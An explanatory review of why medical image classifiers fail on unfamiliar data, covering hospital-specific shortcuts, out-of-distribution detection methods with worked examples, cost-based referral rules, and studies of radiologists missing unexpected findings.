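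For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 networks on four collections, including those from Stanford, the NIH and the Spanish hospital. Each network had to decide whether an image showed any condition from a fixed list. They tested the networks on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, the Boston hospital's MIMIC-CXR. Networks that were more accurate on familiar data were generally more accurate on the Boston images too, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a set of Boston images on which this relationship reversed. It found a set of 55,000, about three quarters of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60.

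An invented example shows how both correlations can come from the same test. Three models from one hospital, A, B and C, are each tested on 1,000 X-rays at another. Of these X-rays, 250 are from patients with a chest drain and 750 are from patients without one.

| Model | Accuracy, first hospital | Accuracy, all 1,000 patients | 750 without a drain | 250 with a drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 84% | 80% | 96% |
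| B | 90% | 81% | 82% | 78% |
| C | 88% | 78% | 84% | 60% |

Model A is best at the first hospital and best overall at the second, with 840 correct answers against 810 for B and 780 for C. But it is the worst of the three on the 750 patients without a drain, and it ranks first overall only because of its large lead on the 250 patients with one. It may have learned to treat drains as a sign of disease, which would help with the patients who have one but cause it to miss disease in some of the others.

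The example also shows that the study's headline result is easy to misread. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an account from the researchers' own department, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second. In the experiment, the "first hospital" was four collections combined. A model can also be the worst of several on a group of patients and still be right for most of them, as model A is for 80% of the patients without a drain. If a hospital can use only one model, and every error does equal harm, A remains the right choice. This becomes a problem when the errors fall on patients whose disease is most urgent or still undiagnosed.

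The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, even though an algorithm selected the images to produce it. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of networks and measured the correlation on another, and the reversal remained when the two groups had entirely different designs. Randomly selected images still showed the strong positive correlation. The images that the networks most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal either.

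The selected patients also differed from the full set in some respects, including sex, race, the presence of medical devices and how often they had certain conditions of the lung lining. This fits the idea that the more accurate networks relied more on cues that failed for particular groups, but Salaudeen and colleagues did not edit the images to identify those cues. The affected share of images also varied widely between tasks. For detecting cancer in tissue slides, it was about a quarter at one hospital and 40% at another, compared with only 6% for recognising objects in different artistic styles.

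Training on four collections therefore did not prevent the reversal. It may still have reduced it, but the study did not compare these networks with any trained on a single collection. Rafferty and colleagues' chest X-ray networks were each trained on one collection, but they cannot be compared directly with these networks because the labels and measures were different.

### Hospital traces in pathology foundation models

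Pathology is a harder test of this view because its foundation models have been trained on unusually large and varied datasets. If varied data is enough to close the gap, the features these models learn should capture the tissue and contain little information about where a slide came from.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, checked this in ten models. They took 2,000 small patches from slides of five cancer types, prepared at five medical centres. For every patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. They then counted how many of these neighbours showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre, added up each count over all patches, and divided the first total by the second. This ratio, the robustness index, is above 1 if cancer type matters more than the centre. Only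 one model, Virchow2, passed that mark, with an index of 1.2. A newer model was not always better, as Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 and its predecessor, Phikon, 0.84.

A classifier may not use all the information in its features, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a simple classifier that gives a patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. They looked at which neighbours had misled it when it confused breast and colon cancer. If the centre had no effect, one in five of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch, but with Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

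A later benchmark, PathoROB, extended the test to 20 models and used about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD and the company Aignostics led its development and published the results in June 2026. Researchers could still predict the hospital of origin from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy, and every model had some weakness. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Larger models with more diverse training data and models that also learned from text reports performed best.

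The benchmark also provides the clearest evidence that scale helps. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the work, reports a fairly strong correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness across the 20 models. However, models trained on more data often also differ in size, age and training method, which may explain part of the correlation.

Grisi and colleagues measured how the traces affect individual patches. They compared each patch's distance to the nearest patches of the same tissue class from other hospitals with its distance to the nearest patches of a different class from the same hospital. The hospital dominates when the second distance is shorter. On a collection of lymph-node slides from Dutch hospitals, tissue class dominated for the typical patch in 13 of 20 models, but the share of patches for which it did not ranged from 9%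 in GenBio-PathFM to over 99% in Hibou-L. All 20 models had a group of hospital-dominated patches on this collection and on two others. When the researchers built simple classifiers that could exploit a shortcut, features with better typical scores led to smaller losses, so the measure is somewhat related to actual errors.

One of the study's comparisons counts against the idea that varied specialist data is enough. The study included DINOv2-B, a network pre-trained on everyday images, as a control. Its typical patch scored higher for robustness than that of 11 of the 20 pathology models, but it was worse than all 20 at separating tumour from normal tissue. Pre-training on pathology slides improved the medical content of every model's features, but in many models it also strengthened the hospital traces.

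Filiot and colleagues, most of them at the pathology company Waiv, tried to remove the traces by training ten existing models further. All ten improved on PathoROB's revised robustness index, which has a maximum of 1, and their average rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.81, while the older Phikon reached only 0.63. The extra training used no images from the Dutch hospitals in the test, so the improvement carried over to new sites. Performance on other medical tasks generally rose too. The average score on 63 whole-slide tasks went from 54.9 to 56.6.

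These are a company's results for its own method. Grisi and colleagues also found that the index ignores more than half of the patches on the Dutch slides for each of the 20 pathology models, because those patches have no informative neighbours close enough to count. But an independent group has reported a similar effect with a different technique. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, added a small trainable component to a foundation model, trained it with strong augmentation, and found fewer signs of the source dataset in the features.

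Training on more varied data has so far given classifiers better features and made them less dependent on which hospital an image comes from, but they still need local testing. In pathology, the most convincing improvements came from targeting a known problem, such as by adding a few slides with different stains or extra training to handle scanner differences. Developers can do this only for differences they know about. Adding data from more hospitals also does not extend the list of diagnoses a classifier can give, so it still cannot report a disease that is missing from the list.

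## The view that a classifier should recognise unfamiliar images and refer them

Developers can lengthen a classifier's list of diagnoses, but some rare diseases will still be missing, and a factory cannot photograph a kind of defect that has never occurred. Some researchers therefore want the classifier to check every image with an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, withhold its answer on doubtful ones and refer them to a person.

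Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made an early case for classifiers that recognise unfamiliar images and refer them. They warned that a diagnostic model may classify difficult images with high confidence when it should flag them for a person, and that the resulting errors could hold back machine learning in medicine. A referral takes a specialist's time, but it lets a hospital use a classifier on the images it handles well without waiting for one that handles every image.

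They also distinguished predicting whether the classifier will get an image wrong from predicting whether the image comes from a different source than the training data. The two are easy to confuse, but a classifier may correctly label a mole photographed in unfamiliar lighting and still mislabel an early melanoma in an ordinary photograph. Hospitals care mostly about errors, while most of the methods below measure unfamiliarity.

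### From a score to a referral

Nearly all detectors follow the same procedure. The developer takes, say, 1,000 familiar images that were not used in training and computes a familiarity score for each. The developer then sets the threshold at the score that 950 of the images exceed. In use, the program scores each new image in the same way and refers it to a person if the score is below the threshold.

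Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, see it as an advantage that developers can set this threshold without unfamiliar images. Developers don't have to guess what will turn up. But the threshold then controls only the false alarms, which will be about 5% of familiar images. To learn how many unfamiliar images the detector will miss, developers have to test it on unfamiliar images of some kind, and the result holds for that kind.

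Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 photographs, of which 10 are unfamiliar, and its detector accepts 95% of familiar images and 30% of unfamiliar ones (an FPR at 95% of 30%). The detector refers 7 of the 10 unfamiliar photographs and about 50 of the 990 familiar ones, so only about one in eight referred photographs is unfamiliar. The other three unfamiliar photographs still receive an ordinary diagnosis.

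### Scores from the classifier's own output

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simplest score available, the highest probability that softmax gives to any class:

familiarity(x) = largest p(class k | x)

The assumption is that an unfamiliar image resembles no class strongly, so the classifier spreads its probability over several classes. In their tests, the score could help separate familiar from unfamiliar images even when it was high for both. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but it gave most real digits even higher probabilities, and the AUROC for separating digits from noise was 90%. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs showing ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the AUROC for separating those photographs from pictures of scenes was 95%. The score also separated that classifier's correct answers from its errors,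 with an AUROC of 93%.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the score as a baseline that is still not trivial to beat. Industrial researchers also use the score, and *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) includes it among the standard methods for flagging unknown types of fault.

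Softmax discards the overall height of the raw scores. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that keeps it. They define the energy of an image as minus the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by, so a familiar image should have low energy. It is simpler to work with the negative energy, known as log-sum-exp:

familiarity(x) = ln(exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score K))

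Three photographs can have the same softmax probabilities but very different energies:

| Raw scores (mole, melanoma, vascular lesion) | Top softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 6 | 0.936 | 10.07 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 4.07 |
| −6, −9, −10 | 0.936 | −5.93 |

If 95% of held-out skin photographs have a log-sum-exp above 7, the program answers "mole" for the photograph in the top row and refers the other two. No threshold on the softmax probability could separate them, because the logarithm of the top probability equals the top raw score minus log-sum-exp. Here that is 10 − 10.07 or 4 − 4.07, which both equal −0.07, so the overall height of the scores cancels out. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives bounds on log-sum-exp. It is always greater than the largest raw score, but by no more than the logarithm of the number of classes,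 which is 1.10 for three classes. The energy score therefore roughly measures how strongly the image matches its best class.

In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, replacing softmax with energy reduced the average FPR at 95% from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the sets, textures and house numbers.

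They also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar images, which would tie the score to how common an image is. Training allows this but does not require it, because the training penalty depends only on the probabilities, and adding 6 to every raw score leaves those unchanged. Familiar images do tend to score higher in practice, but a developer needs to confirm this for each classifier. Energy can also fail as softmax does on inputs very far from the training data, where a ReLU network's raw scores grow with distance. For example, doubling the scores from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises log-sum-exp from 4.07 to 8.00, so the more distant input looks more familiar.

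Some newer methods limit that growth by reshaping the network's features, the numbers from which it computes the raw scores. ReAct (2021), for example, clips unusually large feature values, because its developers had noticed that unfamiliar images produce them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives such methods from a general theory. In this theory, the best way to reshape the features depends on how the unfamiliar images' features are distributed. Clipping large values suits noisy unfamiliar data, while removing small values suits data with more extreme values. This is a problem for a hospital, which would have to choose a method before knowing what the unfamiliar images will look like.

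### Disagreement between networks

A developer can train several networks and check whether they agree. Networks that rely on different cues may agree on familiar images but disagree on unfamiliar ones. For example, the three toy pneumonia classifiers agreed about a pneumonia patient at the training hospital but gave probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 at the new one.

One common measure of disagreement uses entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest for an even split:

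disagreement(x) = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

At the new hospital, the three classifiers' average prediction is 0.50, which has an entropy of 0.69. Their separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.47, and subtracting this from 0.69 gives a disagreement of 0.22. At the training hospital, the disagreement is zero. The subtraction is needed because the average would also be 0.50 if all three classifiers predicted 0.50, which can happen when an image is familiar but ambiguous.

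Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell showed in 2017 that such ensembles can guard against overconfidence on anomalous inputs, according to *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018). The method assumes that the networks agree only where the training data supports their answer. If a shortcut such as a surgeon's ink mark improves predictions on the training data, every network may learn it, and they will then agree on the same wrong answer. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation as one network.

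### Distance from the training images

A classifier's final layer only has to separate the listed classes. The layers before it may contain more information about what is unusual in an image. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured how far an image's features lie from those of each class. They compute the mean μ of the features for every class, and one matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how much the features vary and vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image x, with features f(x), to a class is then

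distance² = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides by the variation, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where familiar images hardly vary. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 1, an image 3 units from the mean along the first has a squared distance of 1, while an image 3 units from the mean along the second has a squared distance of 9. Only the second image is unusual, although both have the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

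Lee and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images and setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar ones. The softmax score detected 32% of the house numbers, and the Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. Adding distances from earlier layers raised this to 91%, and slightly adjusting each image before scoring raised it to 96%. Much of the gain came from the earlier layers, where features describe simple patterns and are not yet limited to what the network needs to tell the classes apart.

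The formula assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud of features, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this on the grounds that if the classes do have that form, the correct probabilities follow a softmax formula. The reverse does not hold, since a softmax classifier can work well on features of other shapes. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on a network's features and rejected the bell shape for every class. The error can matter when, for example, photographs of moles from two types of camera form two separate clouds. Their mean then lies in the empty space between them, and an image that lands there gets the best possible score.

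Sun and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring the distance to actual training images. They scale every image's features to length 1, which they found essential to good performance, and then find the training images nearest to the new one:

unfamiliarity(x) = distance from x to its k-th nearest training image

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. A larger k prevents one odd training image from making images near it look familiar. The detector has to store the features of the training images, but fast search methods keep the delay to milliseconds even for very large collections.

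They compared several scores on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, using five sets of unfamiliar images. The figures are false positive rates at a 95% true positive rate, so lower is better.

| Score | Average | Best of the five sets | Worst of the five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 58% | 45% | 66% |
| Energy | 38% | 10% | 55% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38% | 6% | 84% |
| Nearest neighbours | 29% | 19% | 48% |

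The variation within each row matters at least as much as the averages. The Mahalanobis distance was excellent on one set but let through five images in six on another, so a developer who tested it on only one of them could have drawn the wrong conclusion. How the network was trained also had a large effect. With a training method that pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the nearest-neighbour score accepted only 11% of unfamiliar images on average, but it still accepted 39% of those from CIFAR-100, a related collection of small photographs of other kinds of object.

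Mondal and colleagues cite later large-scale evaluations in which no detector consistently beat the others. They report that their method was the only one of 21 to rank in the top three on every combination of dataset and network they tried, but they were evaluating their own method.

Distances in feature space also can't flag an unfamiliar image unless the features record what makes it unfamiliar. Training a network to recognise an enlarged heart does little to make it record the state of the lungs. An X-ray that shows a collapsed lung and a normal heart could then land in the middle of the "no finding" images, and neither distance would flag it.

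### Models of what images look like

A more direct approach ignores the classes and models the images themselves. A developer trains a generative model, a network that learns the distribution of the training images and can produce new ones like them. Some of these models can compute a likelihood for any image, the density p(x) that the model assigns to it. The detector would refer images with low likelihood. This is appealing because a low p(x) seems to be what "unfamiliar" means.

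Nalisnick and colleagues found that using a generative model's likelihood to detect unfamiliar images can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a more likely image. CIFAR-10's own test photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per image, which corresponds to a density about 2 to the power of 3,300 times higher for the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model ranked the two sets in the same order, and so did an average over five Glow models. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

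Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the range of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The average colours are about the same, but the house numbers vary less around them. As a simplified example, suppose the pixel values in familiar images vary around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 2, and the model has learned this distribution. For a pixel that deviates from grey by d, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus d²/8. The average d² is 4 for familiar pixels, which lowers the logarithm by 0.5. If the pixels in an unfamiliar image have a standard deviation of 1, their average d² is 1, which lowers it by only 0.125. The unfamiliar image therefore scores 0.375 higher per pixel value, or 1,152 higher over the whole image, even though the model is perfectly accurate about its training data. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed the prediction by fading images towards grey, which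 raised their likelihood. A detector of this kind might therefore rate a washed-out X-ray as more typical than a good one.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) describes the same bias in terms of complexity. It found that likelihood fell as images became more complex, from flat colours to random noise, and that a simple estimate of complexity would detect unfamiliar images about as well as the likelihood did. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed the bias in rectified flows, a recent type of image generator. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives it as the reason generative models perform poorly against detectors built on classifiers.

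A model that assigns such high likelihoods to house numbers still never generates any. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain why by distinguishing density from probability. Probability is density multiplied by volume, and a region can have a very high density but almost no volume. Suppose a model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over a line of length 10 and the remaining 1% over a line of length 0.001. The density is about 0.1 on the long line and 10 on the short one. A point on the short line has about a hundred times the likelihood, but the model would generate one only once in a hundred attempts. Simple images occupy such thin regions because they can vary in fewer independent ways. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the number of ways an image could vary under the model, and accept the image only if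 both that number and the likelihood are high.

An earlier remedy treats unusually high likelihoods as a warning too. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking whether an image's likelihood is close to the usual values for training images. This catches the images of house numbers but misses unfamiliar images whose likelihoods fall in the usual range.

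### Reconstruction error

Another family of detectors asks a network to reproduce the image and measures how badly it does:

unfamiliarity(x) = average squared difference between x and its reconstruction

The traditional tool for recognising unfamiliar images is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. The assumption is that a network trained to compress healthy chest X-rays will rebuild those well and anything else badly. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, explain that the right length for the list is hard to find. If the list is too short, the network cannot rebuild even familiar images, and if it is too long, the network can also copy the unfamiliar images it should fail on. The best length differs between datasets.

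Their alternative uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images step by step. They add noise to an image and have the model remove it. With a little noise, most of the original remains visible and the model can restore it, but with a lot, the model has to fill in the missing content from what it learned in training, and the result drifts towards a familiar image. The amount of noise serves the same purpose as the list's length, but nobody has to fix it in advance. Graham and colleagues reconstruct each image from 100 noise levels, compare each reconstruction with the original in two ways, express every difference relative to the usual value for familiar images, and average the results.

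They compared this with older methods on models trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROCs, so a value below 50% means the method tends to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones.

| Method | House numbers | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 pictures flipped upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6% | 52% | 51% |
| Typicality | 89% | 40% | 50% |
| Autoencoder error | 3% | 75% | 50% |
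| Diffusion error | 98% | 69% | 63% |

The diffusion method solved the case that the likelihood models had failed on, but it was only moderately good at recognising faces as unfamiliar, which CIFAR-10 does not include as a class. It is also slow because it runs the network 5,050 times per image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* describes a faster variant that skips the reconstruction. It follows the image through only five steps of added noise and measures how the model's estimated corrections change from step to step. This took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a reconstruction method.

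Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that reconstruction has a deeper weakness, which remains even if the diffusion model is perfect. They split the difference between the average error on unfamiliar and familiar images into two parts:

error gap = (difficulty of unfamiliar images − difficulty of familiar images) + mismatch

Difficulty here means the error that would remain even if the model had been trained on that kind of image, because noise permanently destroys some detail. Mismatch is the extra error from having trained on a different kind, and it is never negative. Suppose familiar photographs have a difficulty of 10, while plain unfamiliar ones have a difficulty of 3 and a mismatch of 4. The unfamiliar photographs then have a total error of 7, so the detector rates them as more familiar than the familiar ones. Simple images can therefore escape detection by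 reconstruction for much the same reason that they escape detection by likelihood.

Javid and colleagues also measure how strongly the network's internal features respond when they alter the noisy image slightly, because this can differ between two images with equal reconstruction errors. They report that combining this measurement with reconstruction error raised the average AUROC by about six percentage points over the strongest earlier methods. They developed the new method themselves, but the argument about difficulty does not depend on their result.

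### Training with examples of unfamiliar images

All of the detectors so far can do without unfamiliar images in training. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced, drops this restriction. During training, the developer shows the classifier a large collection of unrelated pictures and penalises it for favouring any class on them. Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to energy. Writing L(x) for log-sum-exp, they add this to the ordinary penalty:

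extra penalty = max(0, a − L(familiar image))² + max(0, L(outlier) − b)²

Training pushes the scores of familiar images above a and those of outliers below b. Because a is higher than b, this leaves a gap for the threshold. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this training cut the average FPR at 95% from 33% with energy alone to 3%, compared with 9% for outlier exposure.

Liu and colleagues took the outliers from a set of 80 million small web pictures, after removing the CIFAR images. The test sets of scenes, textures and house numbers were different collections, but a sample that broad probably contains many pictures like them. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, in the ideal case, an energy score trained this way is equivalent to a two-class classifier that separates familiar images from those in the outlier collection. The method is not trained directly on any other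 kind of unfamiliar image.

Training a detector on outliers helps most with the kinds of unfamiliar image that people can foresee. A hospital could easily collect blurred photographs and pictures of shoes and hands, and a detector trained on them would probably stop the skin classifier from diagnosing a shoe. Rare skin diseases matter more, but a developer with plenty of photographs of one would usually do better to add it to the list of diagnoses than to use the photographs as outliers.

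### When a referral is worth its cost

The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images, is a convention for comparing detectors and takes no account of what errors or referrals cost. A principle known as Chow's rule, after the pattern-recognition researcher C. K. Chow, does so. It recommends referring an image when the expected cost of letting the classifier answer exceeds the cost of asking a person. If every error costs the same, the condition is

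(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a referral

where p is the probability of the classifier's preferred answer. Suppose an error costs £400 and a dermatologist's review £20. The mole with a probability of 0.936 has an expected error cost of about £25.50, so the program should refer it. At a probability of 0.997, the expected cost is about £1 and the classifier should answer. The two costs are equal at a probability of 0.95.

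Errors in medicine rarely cost the same, so a classifier should be more certain before it risks the more expensive one. If a missed melanoma costs £20,000, an unnecessary operation £200 and a referral to a dermatologist £20, the classifier should call a lesion benign only when the probability of melanoma is below 0.1%. At that probability, the expected cost of a missed melanoma is 0.001 × £20,000, or £20, the same as a referral. The classifier should call a lesion malignant only when the probability is above 90%, because 0.10 × £200 is also £20. It should refer every lesion between those limits to the dermatologist.

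The rule needs correct probabilities, which a classifier cannot supply for an unfamiliar image. In principle, an OOD detector can provide the missing information. Suppose the detector's score implies a 5% chance that a photograph shows a disease missing from the list, in which case any answer is wrong. The classifier gives "mole" a probability of 99%, assuming the photograph shows something on the list. The chance of an error is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, and with the equal costs of £400 the expected cost is about £24. The program should therefore refer the photograph, although the classifier's probability alone would give an expected cost of only £4.

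Turning a score such as log-sum-exp into that 5% is difficult because it requires estimates of how often unfamiliar images arrive and what scores they tend to get. A clinic cannot estimate either with confidence for diseases it has not seen. Developers therefore set a fixed threshold instead, based on how many referrals the staff can handle.

Chow's rule in this simple form also treats the person as always right. If the dermatologist gets 3% of such lesions wrong, a referral costs £20 plus 0.03 × £400, or £32. The mole with an expected error cost of £25.50 should then stay with the classifier.

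## The view that experts also miss what they do not expect

Referring an unfamiliar image to a person helps only if that person judges it better than the classifier would. Experts also supply most of the training labels, directly or through their written reports, and set the standard that a classifier has to match. Researchers who hold the fourth view argue that this standard is unreliable when an image contains something unexpected. For example, if a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the image may enter a training set labelled as normal.

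### A gorilla and a breast tumour

People who concentrate on one task often fail to notice something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the people counting passes in a film of a ball game did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. In 2013, Drew, Vo and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to scroll through five chest CT scans, each a stack of cross-sections, and look for lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of such experiments. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. All 25 people in an untrained comparison group also missed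 the gorilla, and they were worse at finding the nodules.

Readers of medical images also commonly look at real lesions without reporting them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a traditional classification of missed lesions based on eye tracking. In about a third of misses, the reader never looks at the lesion. In another third, the reader looks at it for less than about half a second, and in the rest, the reader examines it at length without reporting it.

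What people search for affects what else they notice. Wolfe points out that nodules are small, round and white, whereas the gorilla was large, irregular and black. Hults and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones were more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey object than a light grey one. The pattern reversed when people tracked white shapes. This filtering presumably helps radiologists find nodules quickly. Because missing a gorilla does not harm a patient, the gorilla experiment leaves open whether radiologists would overlook a real disease in the same way.

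*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists miss a real tumour when they are looking for something else. Fifty radiologists, half of them still in training, marked every nodule of at least 3 mm in a series of chest CT scans. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. The tumour was visible on 17 of the scan's 66 cross-sections. When asked afterwards, 33 of the 50 radiologists (66%) said that the scan showed no signs of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said that it showed no swollen lymph nodes. The true number who missed the tumour may be slightly higher, because two of the 17 who said they had seen signs of breast cancer had just answered that they noticed no other medically relevant finding.

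Experience did not seem to help. The radiologists who missed the tumour had practised for about as long, and found about as many nodules, as those who saw it. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than the others. Hults and colleagues describe a much larger survey, in which 699 anaesthetists and trainees reviewed five simulated surgical patients. One patient's chest X-ray had a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart, and only 34 people reported it. The reporting rate was 5.4% among those with up to five years' experience and 2.7% among those with 16 years or more, but the second figure represents only two people. The survey asked only for comments on the case, so some participants may have seen the gorilla without mentioning it.

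Williams and colleagues then showed the tumour scan to 30 other radiologists to check that the abnormalities were visible. Only one missed the tumour (3%), and three missed the lymph nodes (10%). This group read two scans instead of seven, and for each scan they ticked the abnormalities they saw on a short list that included a breast mass. The result shows that radiologists can see the tumour when a checklist names it, so poor visibility does not explain the first group's misses. It does not show how many such misses hospitals could prevent with a general instruction to report anything abnormal. Like a classifier's list of classes, a checklist is limited to what its designer included. It gives no reminder of other diseases, although a radiologist can still report them.

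The first group's task also differed from ordinary practice, because Williams and colleagues asked them to look only for nodules and told them nothing about the patients. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, hospitals typically expect radiologists to report incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the purpose of the scan, and radiologists may have specific search strategies for them. Radiologists at work would therefore probably miss such a tumour less than 66% of the time.

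Hults and colleagues also describe a comparison closer to practice, in which neuroradiologists doing routine readings of MRI scans missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients known to have them (35%). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients, missing about 8%. The instructions may have made these two more willing to report doubtful spots, as well as better at directing their attention.

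Not all such misses are inattentional blindness in the strict sense. Hults and colleagues, including one of the psychologists behind the original gorilla film, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most do not clearly establish it. Their definition requires the object to be completely unexpected, but radiologists may always give some attention to incidental findings. The tumour scan contained two unexpected abnormalities, and noticing one could have prompted a search for others. It also contained 11 nodules, and finding one abnormality can make a reader less likely to report another, an effect radiologists call "satisfaction of search". Wolfe notes, however, that readers do not simply stop looking once they have found something.

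Why an expert misses a tumour affects which remedies are likely to work. Tests of attention and vigilance predict how well people find a second target that they know may be present, but a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little evidence that tests of cognitive ability predict who will notice an unexpected object. If that holds in radiology, a hospital could not solve the problem by hiring staff who are more attentive. Hults and colleagues suggest a further review by someone with a different task or different expectations.

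Some visual aids may narrow attention further. In one experiment covered by the review, surgeons and trainees guided a camera through a model head that contained a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. Of the 17 who used an ordinary display, 12 noticed at least one of these, compared with only one of the 15 whose display outlined the anatomy. The group with the outlines did steer more accurately. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestion, because the participants missed things the display gave no information about. A later experiment with 73 surgeons and trainees found no such effect, perhaps because the participants only watched a video of an operation and did not have to manage the equipment.

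### Why a rational observer misses rare targets

Even when people know what to look for, they miss more targets if targets are rare. This is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe describes a 2005 test he ran with Horowitz and Kenner, in which untrained people searched for tools in cluttered pictures designed to resemble the overlapping shapes in X-rays of luggage and patients. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports miss rates of 7% when half the pictures contained a target, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. False alarms fell as misses rose, as would be expected if people raised their criterion, the amount of evidence they require before they report a target.

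A perfectly rational observer would also change the criterion. Suppose the evidence, in standard deviations, averages 0 for normal images and 2 for abnormal ones, so that the observer's discriminability (d′) is 2. Suppose also that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The observer then makes the fewest errors by calling an image abnormal only when the evidence exceeds

criterion = d′/2 + ln((1 − prevalence)/prevalence)/d′

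| Prevalence | Best criterion | Abnormal images missed | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 83% | 0.2% |

The observer is equally good at telling the images apart in every row. At 2% prevalence, the observer makes the fewest total errors by missing 83% of the abnormal images. Of 1,000 images, 20 are abnormal and 980 normal. With a criterion of 2.95, the observer makes about 18 errors, nearly all of them misses. With a criterion of 1, the observer would miss only three abnormal images but flag about 155 normal ones.

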